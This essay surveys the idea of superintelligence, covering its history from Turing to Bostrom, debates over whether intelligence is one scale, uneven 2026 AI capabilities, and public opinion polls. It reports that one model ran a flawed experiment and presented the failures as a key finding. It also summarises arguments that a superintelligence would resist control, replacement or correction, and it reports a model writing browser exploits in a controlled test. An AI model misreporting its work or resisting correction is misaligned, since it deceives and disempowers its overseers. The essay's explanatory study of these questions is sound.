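# Superintelligence in the public mind: how people picture a world where humans are no longer the most intelligent

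## What "superintelligence" means and where the idea came from

Superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than the best human minds. In principle it could be biological, but nearly everyone who uses the word now means a machine. Nobody has built one yet. Chess programs have beaten people for decades, and the AI systems of 2026 beat them at many other tasks, but superintelligence means a broader superiority than outperforming people at particular tasks. Mathematicians had worked out the main lines of the idea by the mid-1960s, decades before today's AI systems.

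### Superintelligence, AGI and human-level AI

Most writers start from the definition in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect whose mental performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a machine that is only slightly better than people at most things, or vastly better at only a few. The definition applies whatever the machine runs on and whether or not it has conscious experience. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought consciousness might matter a lot morally but set it aside to ask what such a machine would do.

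*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave an earlier definition, which required a superintelligence to excel in fields including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills", so a very fast calculator would not qualify. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

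Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, which is less than superintelligence requires. There is no agreed test for it. Human-level AI is a looser term, usually for a system about as good as a typical person at most mental work, and many people use it to mean AGI.

Deep Fritz, a chess program that Bostrom offered as an example of what superintelligence is not, can show how the terms come apart. As it stands, Fritz fits none of them, because it plays superb chess and does nothing else. Suppose its programmers kept widening it until it could do most desk jobs about as well as the people who now hold them. That would be human-level AI. It would become AGI once no mental task remained that people can do and it cannot, including picking up a trade it had never met. It would be superintelligent when its lead over people in nearly everything,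 from physics to persuasion, was as lopsided as its lead in chess. (If the lead covered only one field, say engineering, Bostrom would call it an "engineering superintelligence" and always state the restriction.)

In practice these categories are hard to separate, partly because nobody has settled which humans to compare machines with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in upbringing, schooling and the tools available to them. Even with a fixed reference point, it argues, human skill suits a fairly narrow range of problems and is not strictly general. The choice of standard also greatly changes how capable AGI has to be. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AGI means matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. If AGI instead had to match the best human in each field, it would already outdo everyone alive,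 since no one is both the world's best chemist and its best translator, and the remaining step to superintelligence would start to look small.

Companies and surveys define advanced AI in different ways. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind grades systems by level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces another term, "high-level machine intelligence", to an expert survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, where it meant a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts, a group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, uses the same term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a far higher bar, so forecast dates based on the two definitions are not interchangeable.

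This looseness lets people talk past each other. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts the published definitions of AGI into those about learning new things, those about matching human cognition and those about economic usefulness, and blames the confusion for claims that AGI is already here. The laboratories say AGI is coming soon, but according to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term has drifted from its meaning in technical papers. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers use AGI and superintelligence interchangeably and so obscure the question of what happens once AGI exists. That seems right, since one of the main things people disagree about is whether superintelligence would follow AGI within months or decades. In the expert surveys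 that Bostrom reported in 2014, respondents as a whole put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of human-level machine intelligence and 75% within thirty.

### From Turing to Bostrom

Nineteenth-century novelists had explored the idea, but its non-fiction history more or less begins with a radio talk by Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer. He gave the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, in about 1951 on the BBC programme The '51 Society. Turing (1951) argued that once machines began to think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

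Turing left it at a remark. The argument came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with a claim that now reads strangely: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The reasoning that made the paper famous takes only a few lines:

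1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
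5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Given the definition, the first three steps are hard to fault. The fourth is an empirical assumption that each generation of machines will be able to find the next improvement. Improvements might get harder faster than the machines get cleverer. They might also depend on things that cleverness alone can't supply quickly, such as chip factories and electricity. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is a stronger claim than his argument supports.

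Evidence on this point is recent and thin. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane wrote in 2025 that the explosion remained theoretical and that no known design had been shown to improve itself unaided. In November 2026 METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, found that models inside the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, and attributed most of the change to AI agents helping with the research. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and investor, objected that the conclusions were too hard to verify, and an Anthropic co-founder accepted that the company's redactions made checking harder. If METR is right, the feedback loop that Good described has begun, though people are still part of it. A doubling is consistent with the early part of an explosion, but also with gains that will run out in a few years.

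The fifth step has a condition that readers can easily miss, because some versions of the quotation, such as the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, stop just before it. Good sounds like a plain enthusiast in those versions, because they omit his point that the outcome depends on whether the machine cooperates.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, did not think such a machine would stay docile. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, and replied that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge called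 the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had used it for the ever-faster pace of technology in general. Vinge narrowed it to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, networks, people closely joined to machines, or improved biology.

Vinge also distinguished two things that "super" can mean. A mind might be like a human one but faster, or it might be better in kind. Vinge suggested that if a dog's mind ran at enormous speed, a thousand years of dog life might still not add up to one human insight. Most speculation was about faster minds, but Vinge thought the second kind was a better guide to what would come. Vinge also wrote more frankly than Good about how this might fail. If nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware,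 progress would level off, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

Bostrom's 2014 book turned these scattered ideas into a long, systematic argument. It avoided the word "singularity", which he thought had too many meanings and millenarian overtones. The preface compares humans facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Unlike gorillas, humans get to build the more intelligent party. But Bostrom judged the problem of controlling a superintelligence "quite difficult" and expected only one chance to solve it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. He did not claim that a breakthrough was near. He also warned that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", but thought that ignoring the subject was worse.

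The dates in these texts deserve some caution. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, and he was wrong. Two later predictions could still prove right. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and Bostrom's 1998 paper made a case for the first third of this century.

Bostrom's book brought the word to wealthy readers. Elon Musk and Bill Gates took up its warnings within a year, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, praised it in 2015. Companies later began to use the word: a start-up called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence", which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats as a product roadmap as much as a concept. The same work notes that Altman increasingly names superintelligence, rather than AGI, as the goal. Campaigners and some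 politicians used the word for something they wanted to ban. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. But the order itself, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, refers to the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That definition includes spam filters. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and by December federal websites were using both terms, sometimes on the same page.

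### How to read a survey about it

Much of what anyone knows about public views of superintelligence comes from polls, and a few basics help in judging them.

How the pollster found the respondents matters most. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses at random. In an opt-in panel, people have signed up to answer surveys, often for small payments. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people for more and others for less, until the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting corrects only for the traits that the pollster measures. People who join online panels may well be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling, which could affect their answers about AI. Polls of whoever turns up are less reliable still. El Louadi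 and Ben Romdhane cite one by the website Live Science, in which 46% of the readers who chose to respond wanted AI development halted.

The margin of error is the uncertainty that comes from polling a sample of people instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave an answer, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. With 250, a common size for a subgroup such as people under thirty, it is about 6. A change from 49% to 52% between two polls of 1,000 could therefore easily be due to chance. The formula assumes random selection, so an opt-in poll's published margin depends on a model of the panel. The margin also doesn't include errors caused by badly worded questions.

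The wording of a question can shift answers more than sampling does. A wording effect is a change in results caused by how the question is put, not by a change in opinion. Pollsters can measure it cleanly by splitting a sample at random, giving each part a different version of the question and comparing the answers. Wording also affects experts' answers. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, which El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also cite, the share who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version of the question. Expert surveys may also draw replies mainly from people who already care about the subject. Bostrom warned of small samples and selection bias in the surveys the 2014 book relied on, and drew only a weak conclusion from them.

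Few respondents arrive with their own definition of superintelligence, so they rely largely on the one in the question. A poll that describes a machine "smarter than all humans" may get different answers from one that describes a helpful system far better than experts at science. Since September 2026, American pollsters have also had to consider that someone who hears "super intelligence" may be thinking of Bostrom's machine or just of the chatbot on their phone.

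## Whether intelligence is one scale on which machines can overtake humans

People who say that machines will "surpass" humans usually have a ladder in mind. Insects stand near the bottom, apes higher up and humans at the top, and machines are climbing past them all. The picture depends on three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a single quantity, as height is.
2. Animals, humans and machines all have some amount of it.
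3. The machines' amount is rising and will pass the human amount.

If all three are true, machines will overtake humans on a particular day, and it makes sense to ask when. If intelligence is not a single quantity, there could be several such days, or none.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this picture the linear model of intelligence and reject it. They attribute it to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow programs to broaden until they were as flexible as people, and to Bostrom, who described machines rising from far below the human baseline to match it, then matching all of humanity combined, and then going far beyond. They add that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on the same model, since plotting intelligence against time requires treating it as a quantity. Good's version could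 perhaps assume less, because it only requires that machines with one skill, designing machines, can build machines that are better at it.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But there are a great many of both, and no natural way to divide them up or decide how much each should count. Two equally reasonable formulas can therefore give the same machine very different overall scores, with nothing to determine which is right, whereas any two accurate tape measures agree on a person's height.

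The obvious evidence for a single scale comes from IQ tests. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is some reason to think that a common factor lies behind the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several separate intelligences, a view that many IQ researchers dispute. Their argument doesn't really need Gardner, though, because even if a common factor explains the pattern in people, the same pattern may not hold for machines. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but it doesn't follow that they can do whatever a person with the same score can do.

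Machines may have a common factor of their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering by 164 to 167. Which model is more capable therefore depends on the subject, although the gaps are small. A single number seems to work tolerably well for comparing similar machines, but this is weak evidence that it would work for comparing machines with people, because they differ far more.

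### Animals, people and strange machines

Animals are hard to rank on a single scale of intelligence. Bats are better than people at interpreting sonar, as Bostrom himself noted, and some fish sense electric fields in water that no human can detect. In the deep sea, nearly all of a person's plans would fail. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard for general intelligence, since they presumably have it despite being bad at spelling. The human standard also changes. People thought of chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it.

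Even so, Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly every reasonable weighting of the tasks gives the same ranking, the ranking isn't arbitrary, and on those grounds it seems fair to put humans above ants. But a single scale fails when each side is well ahead at something, as humans and machines are now.

The philosopher Susan Schneider made an earlier version of this criticism in "The Global Brain Argument", on which Chilson and Schwitzgebel build. She describes "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and counts chatbots among them. Chatbots are too general to count as narrow AI, but they would have to be "dumbed down" in places before their abilities could be mistaken for those of a normal adult. Machines could therefore become superintelligent without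 passing through a humanlike stage, and people waiting for that stage as a warning could be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, but go further. They deny that there is any overall level of intelligence equal to the human one, which even a savant system would have to pass on its way up if intelligence were a linear scale.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also avoid the word "savant", which has been used to stereotype autistic people. They instead contrast familiar intelligence, which resembles the speaker's own, with strange intelligence, which does not. A system can be outwardly familiar, if it acts as people do, or inwardly familiar, if it uses the same mental processes. Familiarity is a matter of degree. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, and they think AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

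Researchers can alter an image so slightly that no person notices, and an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, will then label it as something else entirely. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This weakens the critics' claim that such mistakes prove the program never understood anything. Optical illusions fool people in a similar way, and nobody concludes from them that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one can't conclude that a system is stupid from a single absurd mistake, or that it is broadly capable from a brilliant test score.

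Calling a machine strange can also be a way to avoid explaining it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) criticises the similar phrase "alien intelligence" as "an almost complete dodge" of the philosophical questions. It also rejects any purely behavioural test of intelligence, because two systems can behave identically while one learns far more efficiently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly avoid these objections, since they say what strangeness consists of and separate behaviour from the processes behind it. But they still define intelligence by goals achieved, and in their account a system's inner workings affect how familiar it is but not how intelligent it is.

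*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) makes another argument against the idea of intelligence as a ladder, which is that success at narrow tasks is not progress towards general intelligence. It cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who joked that such claims were like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Some of the paper's examples support this argument better than others. The chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's Watson led to little that was general, but GPT-3, which OpenAI's admirers called a step towards general intelligence, was an ancestor of GPT-6 Astra.

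### What a definition of superintelligence needs

None of this refutes the idea of superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, a machine far better than humans in virtually all domains. A machine would meet that definition if its capability profile, a list of its levels of ability at many separate tasks, were far above the human profile nearly everywhere. Comparing two profiles task by task doesn't require a total score, weights for the tasks, or a common unit for chess and poetry. But many pairs of profiles can't be ranked this way, because each is ahead on some tasks.

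*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) draws such profiles as spokes on a wheel, one for each of twenty domains. Its imaginary superintelligence beats the human on all but three, while its imaginary savant beats the human on only two. These counts are still arbitrary in the way Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain about, because someone has to decide what counts as one domain. Anyone who split the three human strengths into thirty could deny that the same machine was ahead in virtually all domains. How the domains are divided matters less as the machine's lead grows wider.

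Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine with some lasting weaknesses is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. They expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. The argument against a single scale of intelligence doesn't establish this forecast. A difference in design explains why machines gain abilities in an odd order, but it doesn't show that any particular human strength will last. Aeroplanes work differently from birds and can't land on a twig, yet they fly faster and higher than any bird. Similarly, machines could keep a few weaknesses and still outperform people at virtually everything.

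It may also not matter much whether a machine meets the definition, because a few superhuman skills might be enough to give it great power. Breaking into computers may be one such skill. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch, an AI model called GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked them out from security patches that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 was not among the most capable models of the time. A machine with a few skills like this at a far higher level could be dangerous while remaining very bad at much else, though how much power such skills would bring is a separate question.

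### One machine, several dates

When a machine "surpasses humans" depends on what the phrase means, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a competent human scores 100 on each of five tasks, and that a machine's score on each task rises by a fixed amount every year. If the machine starts at *a* on a task and gains *b* points a year, it reaches the human level on that task after (100 − *a*)/*b* years.

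| Task | Score at start | Gain per year | Score after 16 years | Reaches 100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 30 | 560 | 8 months |
| Programming | 60 | 25 | 460 | 1.6 years |
| Negotiation | 50 | 15 | 290 | 3.3 years |
| Planning a project | 40 | 10 | 200 | 6 years |
| Repairing a boiler | 10 | 5 | 90 | 18 years |
| Average of the five | 48 | 17 | 320 | 3.1 years |

The machine becomes better than humans at at least one task after eight months, better on average after about three years, and better at every task after eighteen years. Two forecasters who agree on every number in the table could still give dates more than seventeen years apart if they define surpassing humans differently.

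The average is the most fragile of these. When it reaches 100, a score of about 170 in mathematics offsets a score of about 25 in boiler repair. The date also depends on the weights. If boiler repair counts for half of the total and the other four tasks share the rest equally, the average reaches 100 after 5.3 years instead of 3.1.

Bostrom's definition gives another date again. Take "greatly exceeds" to mean at least double the human score, and "virtually all" to mean four tasks out of five. The machine then becomes superintelligent after sixteen years, when its planning score reaches 200, and it is still worse than a heating engineer at fixing boilers. (Boiler repair is partly manual, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel count grasping things with five fingers as work that takes intelligence.)

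### The uneven machines of late 2026

Real capability profiles in late 2026 were about as lopsided as the invented one. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Someone who looked only at these tests might conclude that machines had already overtaken humans.

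The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, comes closer to measuring a job. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring or drawing up a floor plan, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. There are 240 projects, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* records that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 and 15.8% by the following July. The professionals' work was still better on most projects.

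The index also provides a direct test of whether intelligence is a single scale. If the same things were hard for people and machines, the machines should fail more often on projects that took professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that the machines' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models of mid-2026 could finish in minutes some art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time video game.

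In October 2026, Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the background that a new employee would get, one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best-scoring models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

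Epoch repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for employees on any task.

The test places the models below certain experts at those experts' own jobs, not below people in general. Epoch's staff are specialists working to house standards, and most adults would presumably fail the same tasks. Dropping tasks once machines can do them also makes a test more likely to show machines failing. In the October round, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch now partly automates that work.

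Whether machines or humans do better can change even within a single activity. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of its runs at the strategy game Slay the Spire on the basic setting, but only 17% on the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. AI performance is uneven in research too. Epoch tested whether models could invent a way of training AI as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

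AI's weaknesses have changed over time. One of Schneider's examples, counting, dates from much older chatbots. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the weaknesses are now harder to describe and no longer mainly simple errors. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced work that would probably have taken people months, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and the model noticed neither problem until Mollick complained.

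The third assumption, that machines are gaining, is therefore the best supported of the three. Machines are improving at nearly everything people measure, though at very different speeds. How far they have come is becoming less clear, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

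### How the public makes the comparison

In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 American adult citizens whether AI could currently think better or worse than various people. The sample came from an opt-in panel, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The question presupposes a single scale, and respondents seem to have had little trouble with it. 33% said AI could think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Only 13% gave none of these answers.

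| Compared with | AI thinks better | AI thinks worse |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 52% | 19% |
| Joe Biden | 51% | 17% |
| Kamala Harris | 45% | 22% |
| JD Vance | 43% | 19% |
| Barack Obama | 37% | 27% |
| The average person | 33% | 29% |
| The average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson | 23% | 27% |

YouGov's list of individuals had fourteen options, including "you". Tyson, an astrophysicist, was the only one whom more people placed above AI than below it, so on balance respondents also ranked AI above themselves. The gaps for Tyson, the average person and the average professor are small enough to be chance, but the gaps for Trump and Biden are not.

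Much of those larger gaps probably reflects dislike of the other party rather than a judgment about thinking. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rank AI above Trump, Vance and Elon Musk, while Republicans were more likely to rank it above most of the others. Overall, respondents favoured AI over Democrats by 13 points and over Republicans by 15, but over the average person by only 4, even though the two parties include a large share of average people. Many respondents may have said that AI thinks better than a politician just to insult the politician.

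When YouGov asked about different kinds of thinking, the answers varied. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said it was better and 28% worse, while on creativity 25% said it was better and 37% worse. People who use AI a lot rated it more highly on all three than those who rarely or never use it.

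## What the public expects, and when

YouGov's July 2026 poll asked about AI as it is now. Changes in people's expectations of the future are harder to track because most surveys are run only once, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). One of the few exceptions is a question about robots that YouGov asks twice a year.

### Whether robots will become more intelligent than people

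YouGov asks people in the United States and Britain, "Which ONE, if any, of the following statements do you MOST agree with?" Each round of the American tracker, *Robot intelligence*, has about 1,000 respondents, and each round of the British one, *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, has about 2,000. In the American version, which began in January 2021, people can say that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become more intelligent than humans in the future, or that they never will. They can also choose "none of these" or "don't know", according to Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026).

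*How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (TruePublica, 2023) reports that in October 2023, 50% of Britons said robots would be able to develop higher levels of intelligence in the future, 19% said they would not, and 18% didn't know. That leaves at most 13% who thought it had already happened. In an undated YouGov article on a similar British question, 38% said it would happen in the future, 20% said never, and 21% said it already had. The article probably predates ChatGPT, since its list of things that might count as robots includes nothing more recent than Alexa and Siri. If so, the share saying "never" was almost the same in the later poll, while the share saying "already" was lower. It would be odd if ChatGPT had caused that drop, and two polls are too few to show a trend.

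In the undated poll, 74% of young people thought that robots had overtaken humans or would do so, compared with 53% of those aged 55 and above. Only 12% of 18- to 24-year-olds said it would never happen, compared with 26% of the older group.

The word "robot" makes all these results harder to interpret. When YouGov asked Britons what counts as one, 61% accepted machines such as driverless cars and automatic vacuum cleaners, 49% accepted companions such as Alexa or Siri, and 18% accepted nothing on the list. A respondent who pictures a vacuum cleaner and one who pictures ChatGPT are in effect answering different questions. The American option about the present also refers to "most robots", so even people who think highly of today's AI might reject it.

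This view was more common in the United Arab Emirates, where a third of residents told YouGov that robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence, according to a local news report, *Here's how UAE residents feel about working with robots*. As in Britain, young adults were the most likely to think so, at 39% of those aged 18 to 29. But only one resident in six thought that robots had the emotional capabilities for friendship. One poll in a small, rich country can't represent opinion across Asia or Africa.

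When Americans are asked about AI rather than robots, their answers depend on which humans it is compared with. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that, around the start of June 2026, 43% thought AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than humans', 21% about the same and 17% better. Seven weeks later, in YouGov's July poll, slightly more people placed AI above "the average person" than below. AI can't have improved that much in seven weeks, so the difference more likely comes from the wording, with "humans" bringing to mind what people can do at their best. Gallup (2026) found that Americans increasingly view AI as comparable to people, but not better. In the June poll, 21% of adults under 45 rated AI above humans, compared with 14% of older adults.

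### A puzzle in the Swedish answers

YouGov surveys people who have joined its panel, but *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) used a random sample. Of the 4,046 Swedish adults invited, 1,026 (25.4%) replied, online or on paper, between June and October 2024. Because most people didn't reply, those who did may still have been unusually interested in AI.

The survey asked whether AI development would lead to each of six things "in the future or not". Anyone who said yes then chose a period, from less than a year to more than twenty years. Adding up the periods gives these shares of all who answered:

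| AI will lead to | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57.3% | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| A very large increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 38.8% | 40.9% |
| A very large improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| A very large deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans can't control | 9.5% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
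| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 22.9% | 28.4% |

The last two rows look reversed. More people expected superintelligence than expected machines that merely equal humans at work, though fewer should if superintelligence is the greater achievement.

About 318 people expected uncontrollable superintelligence and 266 expected machines that could do every job, a difference of 52 that is unlikely to be due to chance. The same people answered both questions, so the test depends on how many said yes to one and no to the other. That number is at most 584, if nobody said yes to both. Even then, the difference would be 52/√584, or about 2.2 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 2. Any overlap between the two groups makes the result stronger. So at least about 50 Swedes expected a superintelligence beyond human control from a technology that, in their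 view, would never match people at every job.

Their answers may be consistent. The question about work covered "computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans", so a single exception justifies answering no. Someone who can't imagine a robot nurse or heating engineer should say no, but may still expect a machine that is better than everyone at everything done on a computer. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for this because it requires superiority in virtually all domains rather than all.

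Two other surveys support this explanation. In a YouGov survey that compared AI with professionals, 42% of Americans said AI was better at translating languages and 22% said it was worse. For conducting therapy, 11% said it was better and 58% said it was worse. Experts also find "all jobs" a very demanding standard. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The forecast didn't give the same chance of every occupation being fully automatable until 2116. Fors Connolly's team suspects that its own wording made Swedes more sceptical in the same way.

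More Swedes expected superintelligence than expected machines that can do every job, but the whole difference comes from people who chose "more than twenty years" (10.8% of the sample for superintelligence, against 5.4% for the machines). Up to ten years ahead, more people expected the machines, which is the order one would predict, and by twenty years the two are level. "More than twenty years" may often have been a vague way of saying "one day". People seem readier to say that about superintelligence than about machines that can do every job, perhaps because they have seen superintelligence in many films.

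Worry probably plays a part as well. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by the pattern of their answers, and found three groups:

- **Optimists (46.7%)** nearly all expected medical advances, and 60% expected better living standards. Only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
- **Ambivalents (42.2%)** mostly expected medical advances too, at 81%. But 70% also expected mass unemployment, 69% damage to democracy and 65% uncontrollable superintelligence.
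- **Sceptics (11.2%)** expected little of anything. A third foresaw medical advances, and none foresaw better living standards.

On these figures, roughly four in five of the people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence were ambivalents. For them it came as one of several bad outcomes, which looks more like a general view of where AI is heading than a forecast about what machines will be able to do. The analysis can't show whether these same people denied that machines would do every job, because it left that question out. (The number of groups is also partly a matter of judgment: one statistical criterion favoured three and another favoured four.)

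A cleaner test would be to ask half the sample about superintelligent machines without mentioning control. Logically, fewer people should expect uncontrollable superintelligence than superintelligence of any kind. If they didn't, the frightening detail would be making the scenario seem more likely.

Education was the best predictor of which group people belonged to. Swedes with higher education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents. Based on earlier studies, the researchers had expected men to be optimists, but men were somewhat more likely than women to be ambivalent. Among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, being older was weakly correlated with expecting it sooner, and self-reported knowledge of AI was weakly correlated with expecting it later. Young people in Britain are more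 likely to think that robots will overtake humans, but young people in Sweden don't seem to expect superintelligence sooner.

### Americans who expect everything at once

In October 2025 a poll for Yahoo asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to "come true at some point in the future". Its margin of error was 3.1 points. The tables in Yahoo/YouGov (2025) show that a majority thought each of the five was likely:

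| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
| AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 60% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it anymore | 25% | 63% |
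| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

Some people must have given answers that are hard to reconcile. If 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control, at least 24% must have thought both likely, because the two shares add up to 124%. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% thought it likely that AI would never surpass humans and also likely that it would destroy them.

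These pairs of beliefs can be reconciled. An AI that never outthinks people could still destroy them, for example by running weapons badly or by helping someone build one. It could also match people at every intellectual task without surpassing them. It is harder to reconcile the belief that AI will be too intellectually advanced to control with the belief that it will be no more intelligent than humans, although humans often struggle to control one another.

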